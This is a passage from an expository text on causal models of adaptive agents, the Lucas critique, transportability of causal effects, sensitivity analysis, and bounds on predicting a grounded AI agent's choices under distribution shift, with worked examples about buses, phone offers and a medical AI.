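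They derive the arrow from a simpler case, a program that repeatedly picks one of several options and receives a reward. The odds affect the first reward, which affects how the program chooses the second time. If we leave the first round out of the model, a direct arrow from the odds to the program's policy remains, and it represents the learning process we left out.

Leaving mechanisms out of a diagram can hide a risk. Systems that recommend content may nudge users towards extreme views, which make their clicks easier to predict. In 2021 Everitt and colleagues suggested rewarding such a system for the clicks a model of the user predicts, instead of for actual clicks. In their influence diagram, nothing the system does to the user's opinions affects its reward, so it seems to have no incentive to change them. However, Kenton and colleagues point out that developers often build the user model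 from records of past clicks. The predictions then already reflect how people's opinions shift in response to recommendations, and the system's policy adapts to those predictions. The diagram shows whether the user model comes from such records only if it includes the mechanisms.

### A test for agency

Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world in a different way. The mouse is an agent because it would behave differently if it knew that the cheese had moved. A firm that sets prices to maximise profit is also an agent, because it would charge something else if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe is not an agent, even though it stops the water as well as a plumber could, because it wouldn't change size if the pipe were wider.

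A record of what the rock did would not show this. Orseau and colleagues had earlier defined agents as systems whose behaviour has a short description in terms of a goal. Kenton and colleagues object that the rock might count as an agent on that definition, because its behaviour happens to be optimal. They add that the definition is little use for a system with only two possible actions, because its behaviour can already be described so briefly that mentioning a goal doesn't shorten the description.

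One test for whether the mouse's move is a decision uses experiments on mechanisms. An experimenter changes the odds for the cheese, holds the other mechanisms fixed, and checks whether the mouse moves differently. The experimenter then makes the mouse's position independent of its choice and changes the odds again. If the mouse had been choosing for the sake of the cheese, it should now stop responding to the odds, because its choice no longer affects whether it gets the cheese.

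A similar experiment separates what an agent wants from what it uses to get it. The mouse responds to changes in the ice as well as the cheese. But if its position stops affecting whether it gets the cheese, it no longer has a reason to respond to the ice, because its position mattered only as a means of getting the cheese. The mouse's interest in the cheese doesn't depend on any further effect in the model, so the cheese counts as the utility under this test.

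Kenton and colleagues prove that this procedure recovers the correct influence diagram under five assumptions. Among other things, agents must always maximise expected utility and break ties consistently, and the experimenter must be able to give any variable any mechanism in a way that lets the agents respond. These conditions are plausible in a computer simulation but hard to meet for a firm. When they don't hold, a system that fails to respond may not be an agent, may not have noticed the change, or may have faced a change too small to matter, like the move from q = 0.9 to q = 0.6.

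Whether a system counts as an agent also depends on what we include in it. If someone rewired a heater so that it cooled the room, an existing thermostat would behave as before, so it fails the test. But designers who knew about the rewiring would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat and the process that created it pass the test together. Kenton and colleagues treat most systems trained by reward the same way. A network's policy is frozen after training, so in their sense the agent is the training process. The usual meaning of "agent" is broader and includes the trained network, because it still chooses according to what it observes.

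The maze agents from the previous section illustrate the difference. Moving the pill was a post-policy change for agent A, whose network was already frozen, and it kept following the floor. Agent B's training had included such mazes, so its behavior suggests what A would have learned if the pill had been moved before training.

The choice of variables can affect what appears to be deciding. In another example from the same paper, an engineer draws a blueprint for a thermometer, a factory builds it, and the thermometer reads correctly or not. In a model with all three variables, the blueprint is the decision. If a modeller leaves the blueprint out, the test labels the thermometer as the decision, because people would have built a different thermometer for a different temperature scale. Kenton and colleagues accept this result, and it does little harm to forecasting as long as the analyst remembers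 that the engineer is the one who adapts.

### The Lucas critique

Economists faced the problem of agents that adapt much earlier, when they tried to forecast the effects of taxes and monetary policy. (A government's policy here is one of the conditions people face.) Jacob Marschak discussed the problem in 1953 in a volume from the Cowles Commission, a research group. James Heckman has traced the group's ideas about causal parameters in a history of the subject. In *Interview with James Heckman*, he names Marschak as a mentor who developed the study of causality to answer policy questions.

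The best-known statement is by the economist Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), who credits Marschak and others with having anticipated most of it. Large forecasting models of the time had the form

yₜ₊₁ = F(yₜ, xₜ, θ, εₜ)

where y describes the state of the economy, x is what the government controls, ε is a random shock, and θ is a set of numbers estimated from past data. To evaluate a new policy, economists put new values of x into the equation and kept θ the same. Lucas objected that θ summarises people's decision rules, and that these depend on what people expect the government to do. If λ describes the government's rule for setting x, then θ is really θ(λ). A change in the rule alters x directly, and it also alters θ once people understand it. In a mechanised model, θ(λ) would be an arrow from the government's mechanism to everyone else's.

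Lucas's example of an investment tax credit shows how large the error can be. Suppose a machine costs 100 and loses 15% of its value each year, and a firm could earn 14% on its money elsewhere. Without a credit, a year's use of the machine costs the firm 114 − 85 = 29, since it gives up 114 by the end of the year and is left with a machine worth 85. Suppose the government then offers a credit of 10 on new machines. If the firm expects the credit to last forever, new machines will also cost 90 next year, so the old one will be worth only 85% of 90, or 76.5. A year's use then costs 102.6 − 76.5 = 26.1. If the credit is for this year only, the old machine will be worth 85 again and the cost falls to 17.6, so the firm has a strong reason to buy now.

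The table compares years with and without the credit under three beliefs about how the government behaves. In Lucas's model, the effect on investment is proportional to the last column.

| What firms believe | Cost of a year's use, no credit | Cost with credit | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The credit is very unlikely, but permanent once introduced | 29 | 26.1 | 2.9 |
| It lasts one year and returns after five years on average | 30.7 | 17.6 | 13.1 |
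| It comes and goes every other year | 37.5 | 17.6 | 19.9 |

The largest effect is about seven times the smallest, and the middle one is about 4.5 times the smallest. An influential study by Hall and Jorgenson had implicitly assumed that firms saw every tax change as permanent, although such a credit was meant to be temporary so that firms would invest sooner. Lucas thought the true ratios would probably be somewhat smaller, because firms take time to adjust, but that the credit could still have several times the effect implied by the study.

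The critique became famous for its application to inflation and unemployment. In Lucas's model, sellers who see their own prices rise cannot tell whether demand for their goods has gone up or whether all prices are rising. They therefore produce more when inflation is higher than they expected:

output = normal output + b · s · (inflation − expected inflation)

Here b reflects how easily producers can shift work from one period to another, and s is the share of unexpected price movements that comes from changes in relative demand. Suppose people expect inflation of 2%. Output will be unusually high in years when inflation reaches 5%, so an economist looking at past data might recommend 5% inflation as a permanent policy. But once people expect 5%, the last term is zero and output returns to normal.

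*Rational Expectations and Policy Evaluation in Macroeconometric Models* summarises the complaint that standard evaluations change the government's rule but don't let expectations respond. It proposes a way to let expectations respond within existing forecasting models, and uses it to simulate steady growth of the money supply in two models of the US economy. Lucas didn't dispute that the forecasting models worked well for the near future. He attributed this to forecasters who kept adjusting their equations in response to recent errors, which helps to predict the next few months but not the long-run effects of a new rule.

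### Structural parameters and causal mechanisms

Economists call a parameter structural if it keeps its value when policy changes. Heckman, following Leonid Hurwicz's 1962 work, defines this relative to a class of interventions, so a structural parameter need not stay the same under every intervention. He adds that the term is not tied to any particular formula or estimation method. Pearl's mechanisms are based on much the same idea.

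The definitions differ mainly in how widely they assume relations hold. In Pearl's standard causal models, we may fix any variable and assume that all the other equations still hold. An economist who calls a relation structural still has to say which changes it holds under. The boarding rule with its limit of 3 holds under any change in the fare, so it is structural for fares. It isn't structural for petrol prices, at least among commuters who buy petrol.

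Lucas's inflation equation shows why economists often look for stable factors that underlie behaviour. They can estimate only the product b · s from past data. Lucas expects b to be fairly stable because it depends on tastes and technology. But s falls when the general price level becomes more erratic, because sellers then have less reason to attribute a price rise to demand for their own goods. If relative demand and the general price level contribute equally to the variance of unexpected price movements, s is 1/2. If a new monetary policy triples the variance of the general price level, s drops to 1/4, and output responds half as strongly to the same surprise.

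In Pearl's terms, the sellers' rule with s at 1/2 was a valid mechanism, and it would still give correct forecasts for sellers who didn't know about the new policy. To forecast how informed sellers behave, we need to know how s depends on the policy. A mechanised model can represent both cases by treating the sellers' rule as a variable whose causes include b and the variances. It covers more interventions but relies on more assumptions about what sellers want and how they form expectations.

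### Slow, uninformed and unpredictable agents

Many agents are only partly informed. Suppose one mouse sees where the cheese was after every trial and always heads for the side where it has been more often. After 100 trials, it has seen the cheese on the right about 90 times. If q then changes to 0.1, it takes about another 100 trials before the mouse has seen the cheese on the left as often as on the right. A second mouse uses the same rule but remembers only the last ten trials, so it switches after about six. Both eventually match the pre-policy forecast, but fifty trials after the change, the first mouse is still heading right.

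A mechanised model predicts how an agent will behave once it has finished learning, but not how quickly it will learn. To forecast the mouse's behaviour on the fiftieth trial, we have to model each trial separately and add an equation for how the mouse learns from one trial to the next. That equation is fixed, like the original boarding rule, so the forecast depends on the assumption that the mouse will keep learning in the same way.

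Lucas rejects the hope that people adapt slowly enough for old equations to work for a while, because some changes have immediate effects. For example, when a government announces a temporary income tax surcharge, people have little reason to cut their long-term spending plans, so the share of their remaining income that they spend jumps at once. A reader's comment on an online summary of *Discovering Agents* raises a similar objection to mechanised models. The comment argues that people and other reflective agents can change their policy after a single event, so the line between a one-off change and a change of mechanism is less clear than it is in the model. This objection is fair for people who can be told about a change in one sentence, but it is weaker for the mouse and doesn't apply to a frozen network.

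When nobody tells the agent about a change, the natural forecast is the post-policy one. But an existing policy may already include a way of responding to surprises, so the agent can adapt without changing its policy. Lucas describes consumers who spend in proportion to their expected long-run income, which they estimate from past income, with more weight on recent years. If they get a raise and know it is permanent, their spending rises by the full amount at once. Suppose instead that they don't know it is permanent, that each year counts 0.6 times as much as the next in their estimate, and that they discount the future by 5% a year. Then their spending is up by 43% of that amount in the first year, 66% in the second and 79% in the third.

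That forecast is right only if people keep estimating their income in the old way. Lucas saw no reason to assume they would, especially if a government was deliberately trying to fool them, and he thought their response to such measures was impossible to forecast. He concluded that policymakers who want to predict how citizens will respond "must take the latter into their confidence". Predictability is a practical reason to announce a policy, but it doesn't mean that an announced policy has better effects.

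Not knowing an agent's selection principle matters most when the agent knows about the change. Suppose q falls to 0.4, so that heading left finds the cheese with probability 0.55 and heading right with probability 0.45. A mouse that maximises its chances switches to the left. A mouse that is content with anything within 0.2 of the best might go either way, so the forecast must include both. If q falls to 0.1, the gap grows to 0.4 and both mice must switch. An agent's response to a large change in the stakes can therefore be easier to forecast than its response to a small one, as long as we know roughly what the agent is after. If we don't know whether the mouse likes cheese, an informed mouse might go either way after any change. An uninformed mouse will keep heading right whatever its reasons were, so we don't need to know them.

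## Which assumptions let a prediction carry over to a new setting?

The forecast that three quarters of people in the bus town will ride at a fare of 1 goes beyond anything in the company's records. It relies on four assumptions: that the causal graph is right, that cutting the fare changes nothing else, that no hidden factor distorted the records, and that the boarding rule stays the same at a fare nobody has paid. Any one of these can fail while the others hold, and some are much easier to check.

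### The causal graph is right

A causal graph has an arrow from each variable to every variable it directly affects. Most of the graph's assumptions are in the arrows it leaves out. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, treat each missing arrow as an empirical claim that changing one variable makes no difference to another when the second variable's direct causes and background factors are held constant. The bus company's graph has no arrow from the weather to riding. If rain keeps people at home and the company has tried its fares only in dry months, its forecast for a rainy winter will be too high.

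An analyst can test some missing arrows against data. Suppose the price of petrol affects the fare, the fare affects ridership, and nothing else connects the three. Then petrol prices and ridership should be unrelated among days with the same fare, and if they are related, the graph is wrong.

Passing the test is weaker evidence, because a graph with both arrows reversed implies the same pattern. We can rule out the reversed graph here because one town's bus fares do not set the price of petrol, but we know that from outside the data. Park and Lee (2026) note in *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* that observational data generally do not single out one graph. When choosing what to try next, they therefore keep every set of interventions that could be best under at least one remaining graph.

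### The other mechanisms stay as they were

Modularity is the assumption that changing one mechanism leaves the others unchanged. It fails if commuters take a fare of 1 as a sign that the buses have become unsafe. If this belief adds one point to everyone's dislike, half the town will ride instead of three quarters. Modularity also fails when agents learn of a change and revise their policies.

An analyst can check whether modularity held during past changes by estimating the same mechanism before and after each one. If the boarding rule stayed the same through ten fare changes, it will probably stay the same through an eleventh of the same kind. Those results are weaker evidence about a change that people may interpret differently, such as free travel.

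Often an analyst knows that some mechanisms differ between two settings and needs to know whether the shared ones are enough for a forecast. Pearl and Bareinboim call this the problem of transportability. They draw one graph for both settings, called a selection diagram, and add an extra node S with an arrow into each variable whose mechanism may differ. If a variable has no arrow from S, the analyst assumes its mechanism is the same in both settings. If S points to every variable, no mechanism is assumed to be shared and no result carries over.

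### The transport formula

Suppose a phone company sends an offer to randomly chosen people in one town, where half the population is young, and 80% of the young and 30% of the old accept. The company wants to predict what share would accept in a second town, where only 20% are young. The towns have different age mixes, so S points to age. S does not point to acceptance because we assume that people of the same age respond alike in both towns.

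Let x be receiving the offer, y accepting it and z age, with a star for the second town. The derivation takes three steps:

1. Split the forecast by age: P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P\*(y | do(x), z) · P\*(z | do(x)).
2. Sending someone an offer does not change their age, so P\*(z | do(x)) = P\*(z).
3. S does not point to acceptance, so P\*(y | do(x), z) = P(y | do(x), z).

Together these give the simplest transport formula:

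P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) · P\*(z)

In the first town the acceptance rate is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.55. In the second it should be 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.40. The company can make this forecast without sending any offers there, because it needs only the age mix from the second town.

Now suppose a rival firm already sells a similar plan to young people in the second town, so only half of them would accept. The true rate is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.34, and the formula is wrong because step 3 no longer holds. In the diagram, S now points to acceptance as well. The first town's trial and the second town's census would look the same whether the second town's young people accepted at a rate of 0.5 or 0.9, so no formula based on those data can give the answer. If the second town had its own record of such offers, and nothing had confounded who received them, the company could estimate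 the rate from that record without using the first town's trial.

Pearl and Bareinboim give a graphical test for whether the formula applies. The first step is to delete every arrow into the offer, since the company will now decide who gets it. The formula then applies if some set of measured variables, unaffected by the offer, blocks every remaining path from S to acceptance. Age blocks the path S → age → acceptance because it lies between the two, but a direct arrow from S to acceptance has no variable in between that could block it. Differences in who used to receive such offers do not matter, because the first step deletes the arrows that represent them.

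This test can miss cases where a more complicated formula would work. *The Do-Calculus Revisited* (2012) describes a procedure for causal effects that finds a formula whenever the diagram permits one. Further assumptions, such as that two influences on a choice add together, can sometimes justify a forecast that the diagram alone does not support.

### Adjusting for the wrong variable

The formula worked because age was the reason the two towns responded differently. Companies often have only a proxy for age. Pearl and Bareinboim use language skill as their example, and the phone company would have a similar problem if it knew only which customers pay through its app.

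Suppose that in the first town 80% of the young and 20% of the old use the app. App users then accept at a rate of 0.70 and everyone else at 0.40. In the second town 32% of people use the app, and there are at least two possible reasons:

| Second town | Same ages, different habits | Fewer young people, same habits |
|---|---|---|
| Share who are young | 50% | 20% |
| App use among young and old | 54% and 10% | 80% and 20% |
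| App use overall | 32% | 32% |
| Forecast after adjusting for app use | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| True acceptance rate | 0.55 | 0.40 |

The adjusted forecast is wrong in both cases. In the first, the company should have kept the original 0.55, because people's response to the offer depends on age and the ages are the same. The path from S to acceptance runs S → app use ← age → acceptance. This path is blocked because two arrows meet at app use, but adjusting for app use opens it. In the second case, the company needs the age mix, which it could work out from app use only if it knew that habits were unchanged. Pearl and Bareinboim conclude from such examples that whether a result carries over depends on why the populations differ, and that statistics on the measured variables may not reveal the reason.

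The weights also change if the variable lies between the offer and the choice, as opening the letter does. The company then has to use the share of recipients in the new town who open the letter. Suppose 60% of the people who open it accept, and nobody accepts without opening it. If 50% of recipients open it in the first town and 70% in the second, acceptance should rise from 30% to 42%. The forecast also fails if something unmeasured, such as general enthusiasm for new gadgets, makes people more likely both to open the letter and to accept.

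### No hidden common cause distorted the record

The phone company randomised its offers. Ordinary records don't come from randomised decisions, so an analyst has to assume there were no unmeasured confounders or find a way to remove their influence.

Recording a confounder usually solves the problem, as it did for the maze analyst who recorded the floor. Recording age would not help in a clinic that Park and Lee describe, where physicians give one treatment to the oldest fifth of patients and another to everyone else. The worse treatment looks better in the record because younger patients receive it, and an analyst can't compare the two treatments among patients of the same age because they all received the same one.

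An analyst generally cannot rule out a hidden confounder from the record alone. A small randomised trial can expose one if its results differ from estimates based on the record.

### The data cover the relevant conditions

The clinic lacks coverage, which statisticians call positivity. Coverage means that every relevant combination of conditions has some chance of appearing in the data. *A Review of Generalizability and Transportability* (2021) lists it among the requirements for applying a study to a new population. If the phone company's trial had included only young people, the transport formula would have no acceptance rate for older people. Coverage is the easiest assumption to check, since an analyst can count the cases in each group, but a combination that appears only rarely in the data can still make a forecast badly wrong.

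Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models*, worked out how wrong for models of an environment. These models predict how the surroundings respond to an action, and they do not predict which action an agent will choose. In the simplest version, the next state depends on the current state and the action:

next state = A · state + B · action + noise

The data come from an agent whose action depends mostly on the state, with random noise of variance σ². If σ is zero, the state fully determines the action, and no amount of data can separate their effects.

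If σ is small, the two effects can be separated in principle, but mistakes about the action's effect add little to the training error. Suppose a model gets the effect of a one-unit change in the action wrong by e. For a given state, the recorded actions have variance σ², so the mistake adds e²σ² to the average squared error. If someone then varies the action freely, with variance 1, the same mistake adds e². Its contribution grows by a factor of 1/σ², which is 4 when σ is 0.5 and 100 when σ is 0.1. Zhang and colleagues prove that errors can grow this much, though a particular model may do better. In their simulations, models trained with little variation predicted the usual actions well and unusual ones badly, and plans based on those models ended far from their goals.

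Records of agents can have the same weakness, like the maze records in which the pill and the floor always matched.

### The equations have the right form

Outside the range the data cover, the forecast depends on the form of the equations. In the company's records, a quarter of the town rides at a fare of 3 and half rides at a fare of 2. These figures fit the original boarding rule if dislikes of 0, 1, 2 and 3 are equally common. They also fit a town where half the people live too far from a stop to ride at any fare, and the other half is split equally between dislikes of 0 and 1.

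| Fare | Everyone can reach a stop | Half cannot reach a stop |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1/4 ride | 1/4 ride |
| 2 | 1/2 ride | 1/2 ride |
| 1 | 3/4 ride | 1/2 ride |

Both towns meet the other assumptions: the fare affects riding, a coin sets the fare, and nothing else changes when the fare falls. If we assume only that a lower fare never discourages anyone from riding, ridership at a fare of 1 could be anywhere from half the town to all of it. To narrow that range, the company could look at where people live, or charge 1 for a few days and count passengers.

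*The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2022) tests how much the form of a model matters for predicting people. It compares economic models, which describe attitudes to risk with a few parameters, with flexible machine-learning methods. The data come from 44 groups of people who had said how much guaranteed money they considered as good as a given lottery. Within a single group, the flexible methods predicted better in 38 of the 44 cases, although usually not by much.

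The ranking changed when Andrews and colleagues trained the methods on one group and predicted another. They measured each error relative to the smallest error that any of the methods could achieve by fitting the new group directly. In the worst 5% of cases, the error was at least 2.62 times that benchmark for the leading economic model, and at least 6.42 times for a flexible method called a random forest. The difference almost disappeared when they used only groups that had seen the same lotteries. The flexible methods were less accurate mainly on new lotteries, where the economic models could still use their formulas. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025), a survey, cautions that more evidence is needed to show how broadly this result applies.

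A causal structure can also help a model forecast new combinations of interventions. Madapathi (2026) tested this in *Outcome-Aware Agents* using simulated environments of 10 or 20 variables. These results again concern the consequences of actions, not the choices of agents. One model had a separate mechanism for each variable, and three others had no such structure. The structured model had the lower three-step prediction error in all 396 paired comparisons. A planner then used each model to avoid unsafe actions. Its score was 0 if it did as well as a planner that knew the true system, and 1 if it did only as well as one that assumed actions have no effect. In the 10-variable environments, when actions set two variables at once, which never happened in training, the planner scored 0.18 with the structured model and 0.28 with the best of the others.

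The advantage depended on having the right variables. When the structured model had to learn its own variables from the data, its planner did worse than all the others. The simulated systems also closely matched the structured model's assumptions, which favoured it.

Madapathi withdrew an earlier claim of a 36-fold safety improvement. In the test behind that claim, the unsafe actions used values outside the range in the training data. When the values fell inside that range, one competing method's rate of unsafe choices dropped from 15.6% to 2.0%. Its earlier errors had mostly been failures to extrapolate, so the test had not shown whether it correctly modeled how one variable affects another.

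### What if everything changes at once?

Critics can object that real changes rarely leave everything else the same. A new tram line, for example, may attract new residents and put the bus company out of business. Even if people keep choosing by the same rule, other parts of a forecast can be wrong, as the forecasts of applicant numbers were in Boston's school system.

Evidence from psychology supports this objection. Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2024), in *Beyond Reweighting*, analysed two projects in which many laboratories had repeated the same experiments, with 680 studies at 65 sites in total. They took the result from one site, adjusted it for characteristics such as age, gender, education and political views, and predicted the result at another. Their 95% prediction intervals contained the actual result less than 95% of the time, and sometimes did worse than intervals with no adjustment.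 Jin and colleagues also cite a study of welfare-to-work programmes in which participants' recorded characteristics explained less than 10% of the differences between sites.

These laboratories were trying to run identical experiments, so a deliberate policy change may well disturb more than a change of laboratory does. The findings show that people with the same age, education and politics may still respond differently in different places, contrary to the assumption in step 3 of the transport formula. An analyst with better measurements might still use the formula, but a short list of demographic facts is often not enough.

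Pearl and Bareinboim reply that anyone who applies a study elsewhere already makes such assumptions. In their view, researchers prefer to "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private", and a diagram at least makes the assumptions public. That is a good reason to draw a diagram, but the diagram does not show how wrong the forecast might be.

### Sensitivity analysis

A sensitivity analysis asks how far an assumption would have to fail before the conclusion changed. Asiaee, Pal and Huling (2026), in *Omitted-Variable Sensitivity Analysis for Generalizing Randomized Trials*, show that, in a linear model, the error from one unmeasured factor is a product:

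error = (how much the factor changes the effect) × (how much the factor differs between the populations)

Suppose the effect differs by at most Γ between people with and without an unrecorded trait, and the share of people with that trait differs by at most Λ between the two settings among people whose recorded traits match. The true effect then lies within Γ × Λ of the estimate. For example, a trial suggests, after adjusting for age, that a discount will raise bus use in a second town by 10 percentage points, but nobody recorded who owns a car. If the effect differs by at most 15 points between car owners and others, and the share of owners at any given age differs by at most 0.4 between the towns, the error is at most 15 × 0.4 = 6 points, so the discount would raise bus use by between 4 and 16 points. The share of owners would have to differ by at least about 0.67 for the discount to have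 no effect.

Choosing the limits is the hard part, because nobody has measured the factor. Asiaee and colleagues suggest asking what would happen if it were as influential as a factor the analyst did measure. Huang (2022), in *Sensitivity Analysis in the Generalization of Experimental Results*, uses a similar comparison for job-training experiments. *Global sensitivity analysis for studies extending inferences from a randomized trial* (2022) directly varies the assumed difference in outcomes between the two populations, without describing the factor.

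Such an analysis can show that one forecast is more fragile than another. *Combining BART and Principal Stratification to estimate the effect of intermediate variables* (2024) estimates how family planning affects women's employment. In Nigeria, the lower end of the estimated range stays above zero unless, among women with the same recorded traits, some unmeasured trait is more than about twice as common in one population as in the other. In Senegal, a ratio of about 1.4 is enough to bring the lower end below zero.

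Jin and colleagues found a way to set the limits from data. In the psychology projects, the unexplained difference between two sites was usually no larger than the difference in recorded characteristics, once both were put on a common scale. Intervals based on this pattern were reliable and much narrower than worst-case ones. They expect the pattern to hold only where researchers are trying to repeat the same study, and not where, for example, one study recruits students and the next only middle-aged people.

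### Partial transport

When no formula gives a single answer, the data may still rule out many answers. *On Transportability for Structural Causal Bandits* (2025) calls an effect partially transportable if the diagram and the data confine its probability to a range narrower than 0 to 1, whatever the unknown mechanisms are. If the phone company doesn't know the second town's age mix, acceptance there must still be between 0.3 and 0.8. If it knows that 20% are young but has no idea how they will respond, and it trusts the figure for the old, the range is 0.24 to 0.44. (This last assumption is finer than a selection diagram can express, since S marks a whole mechanism and not its behaviour for one age group.)

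Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization*, use the same idea to calculate the largest error a classifier could make in a setting nobody has seen. They illustrate the problem with three simple classifiers that predict the same outcome:

| Information used | Error in first training setting | Error in second training setting | Error in new setting |
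|---|---|---|---|
| The outcome's causes and an unstable clue | 1% | 4% | 49% |
| The outcome's causes only | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| A stable effect of the outcome | 3% | 5% | 4% |

The first classifier fails because the mechanism behind its clue changes. The second uses only causes and makes the same number of mistakes everywhere, but the third does much better by using an effect whose mechanism stays the same. An analyst choosing variables for a forecast should therefore ask which mechanisms will stay the same. A variable can be useful even if it doesn't cause the outcome.

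A range may also be enough for a decision. Park and Lee use ranges from other settings to discard actions that cannot be the best. Similarly, if the phone company's offer breaks even at an acceptance rate of 0.2, a range of 0.24 to 0.44 is enough to go ahead. If the offer breaks even at 0.35, which is inside the range, the company should first find out what the young people in the second town want.

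## What can be predicted when only the agent's behaviour is known?

The phone company could make its forecast because it knew which mechanisms two towns shared. An observer of a trained AI system may know much less, since the model that guides the system's choices is hidden. Bellot and colleagues worked out what such an observer can still predict about an agent in a new setting from a record of its decisions and their results. Sometimes the record rules out a certain decision, but sometimes it is consistent with any decision the agent could make.

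### What the observer knows and assumes

The record of an agent's behaviour contains its decision D, the context C it observes before deciding, other variables in its surroundings, and its utility Y, on a scale from 0 to 1. The utility might be the reward used in training or a measurable target such as a patient's recovery. The observer has neither the causal model of the real surroundings nor the agent's world model. Bellot and colleagues use the world model to describe behaviour and make no claim about what goes on inside the system.

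Two assumptions connect the record to the world model. One is that the agent chooses whatever gives it the highest expected utility according to its world model. The other is that the agent is grounded, meaning that its world model gives the true effects of its own decisions in the setting where we observed it:

P̂(v | do(d)) = P(v | do(d)) for every decision d

Here v stands for the values of all the variables, and the hat marks what the agent believes. A grounded medical AI has learned how often each treatment works among the patients it trained on, and how often those patients also have a certain blood pressure. It need not have learned what would happen if something else changed their blood pressure.

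The new setting differs from the old one by a shift σ, and the agent knows about the shift, so this is a pre-policy intervention. The preference gap between decisions d and d′ is the difference in the utility that the agent expects from them:

Δ(d, d′) = Ê[Y | do(σ, d), c] − Ê[Y | do(σ, d′), c]

The observer can't calculate the gap without the world model, but can look for the smallest gap possible under any grounded world model. If this smallest gap is above zero, the agent will not choose d′. An agent is weakly predictable under a shift if the observer can rule out at least one decision in this way, and strongly predictable if the observer can rule out all but one. With only two options, the two definitions are equivalent. Weak predictability may be enough for safety if the excluded decision is the dangerous one.

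### One record, two world models

The medical AI in the paper chooses between treatment 0 and treatment 1, and its utility is 1 if the treatment succeeds. Blood pressure, Z, is either 0 or 1. A background factor, U, covers everything else about a patient. U is equally likely to be 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5, and Z is 1 exactly when U is 1 or 4. The table gives the values of U for which each treatment succeeds in two possible world models, M₁ and M₂.

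| Treatment | Blood pressure | Succeeds in M₁ if U is | Succeeds in M₂ if U is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Z = 1 | 4 | 2, 3, 4 or 5 |
| 0 | Z = 0 | 1, 3 or 4 | 3 or 4 |
| 1 | Z = 1 | 1, 3, 4 or 5 | 1 or 4 |
| 1 | Z = 0 | 2 or 4 | 1 or 2 |

The two models produce identical data. In both, the patients with a recorded blood pressure of 1 are those with U = 1 or U = 4. Treatment 1 works for both of these types, and treatment 0 works only for U = 4. Among patients with a recorded blood pressure of 0, treatment 1 works only for U = 2 and treatment 0 only for U = 3. Overall, treatment 1 succeeds for 60% of patients and treatment 0 for 40%.

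Suppose that every patient now also takes a drug that fixes blood pressure at 1, which is the intervention do(Z = 1). Patients with U equal to 2, 3 or 5 now have a blood pressure at which nobody has ever seen them treated, and the models disagree about them:

| Success rate under do(Z = 1) | M₁ | M₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Treatment 1 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

An agent that holds M₁ will choose treatment 1, while one that holds M₂ will switch to treatment 0. An observer who looked only at recorded patients with a blood pressure of 1 would expect treatment 1, because it worked for all of them and treatment 0 worked for half. That forecast would be wrong for an agent with M₂.

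### When a decision can be ruled out

The paper's Theorem 1 covers shifts that fix one or more variables Z at a value z. For each decision d, it uses three quantities from the record:

- n(d) is the share of cases with context c in which Z already equals z.
- s(d) is the share of cases that also end in success. (If utility can lie between 0 and 1, s(d) is the average utility in those cases multiplied by n(d).)
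- m(d) is the share of all cases in which Z has some other value.

A grounded agent will not choose d′ in context c if some alternative d satisfies

s(d) / (n(d) + m(d)) − (s(d′) + m(d′)) / (n(d′) + m(d′)) > 0

If no alternative satisfies this, at least one grounded world model makes d′ a best choice, so the observer can't exclude it.

If the agent observes nothing before deciding, n(d) + m(d) is 1 and the left-hand side reduces to s(d) − (s(d′) + m(d′)). Fixing Z at z changes nothing for the people who had that value anyway, so a grounded agent must expect the recorded number of successes among them. The record doesn't show how everyone else would do with Z at z. A grounded agent might believe that d would fail for all of them and d′ would succeed for all of them, and the formula allows for that extreme.

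In the medical record, blood pressure is 1 for 40% of patients, so m is 0.6. Treatment 1 succeeds with a blood pressure of 1 in 40% of all cases, and treatment 0 in 20%. The lower bounds on the preference gap are therefore:

treatment 1 over treatment 0: 0.4 − (0.2 + 0.6) = −0.4

treatment 0 over treatment 1: 0.2 − (0.4 + 0.6) = −0.8

Both bounds are negative, so the observer can't rule out either treatment. M₂ reaches the bound of −0.4, since its success rates are 0.4 and 0.8. Together, the bounds limit the gap in favour of treatment 1 to between −0.4 and 0.8, compared with −1 to 1 without data.

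Now take a hospital where 90% of patients already have a blood pressure of 1. Suppose that treatment 1 succeeds with that blood pressure in 80% of all cases, and treatment 0 in 20%. The bound becomes

0.8 − (0.2 + 0.1) = +0.5

Even if treatment 1 failed and treatment 0 succeeded for all of the remaining 10%, treatment 1 would still succeed for 80% of patients and treatment 0 for only 30%. Every grounded agent with this goal will therefore choose treatment 1, whatever else its world model contains.

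This result depends heavily on how common the new condition already was. If the decision doesn't affect Z, then s(d) can't exceed P(z), and m is 1 − P(z), so the bound can be positive only if P(z) is above 1/2. In the medical example P(z) is 0.4, so no pattern of successes and failures could have excluded a treatment. The bus company had never charged a fare of 1, so P(z) is 0, the bound is −1, and any forecast has to come from assumptions about the boarding rule. Theorem 1 is useful mainly for changes that make a common condition universal, which are among the mildest an agent is likely to meet.

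The theorem's denominators matter when the agent sees more about each case. Suppose the hospital's AI is treating a patient with a certain symptom, and that half of the recorded patients with a blood pressure of 1 had it, with the same success rates as the rest. Then n is 0.45, and the bound is 0.40/0.55 − 0.20/0.55, or about +0.36. If only a tenth of them had the symptom, n is 0.09 and the bound is 0.08/0.19 − 0.12/0.19, or about −0.21. The bound falls because the symptom may depend on blood pressure. Once the drug raises their blood pressure, the 10% of patients who used to have the other value might all develop the symptom, and they would outnumber the 9% whose responses are on record.

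Bounds of this kind are older than their application to agents. Bellot and Dhir (2026), in *Foundation Models for Partial Causal Identification*, credit the economist Charles Manski with a 1990 version for the effects of treatments. If x is a treatment and y an outcome, and all we have is a record in which people chose their own treatment, then

P(x, y) ≤ P(y | do(x)) ≤ P(x, y) + 1 − P(x)

If the people who didn't take the treatment had taken it, all of them might have had the outcome, or none. Bellot and colleagues apply the same reasoning to what an agent could believe.

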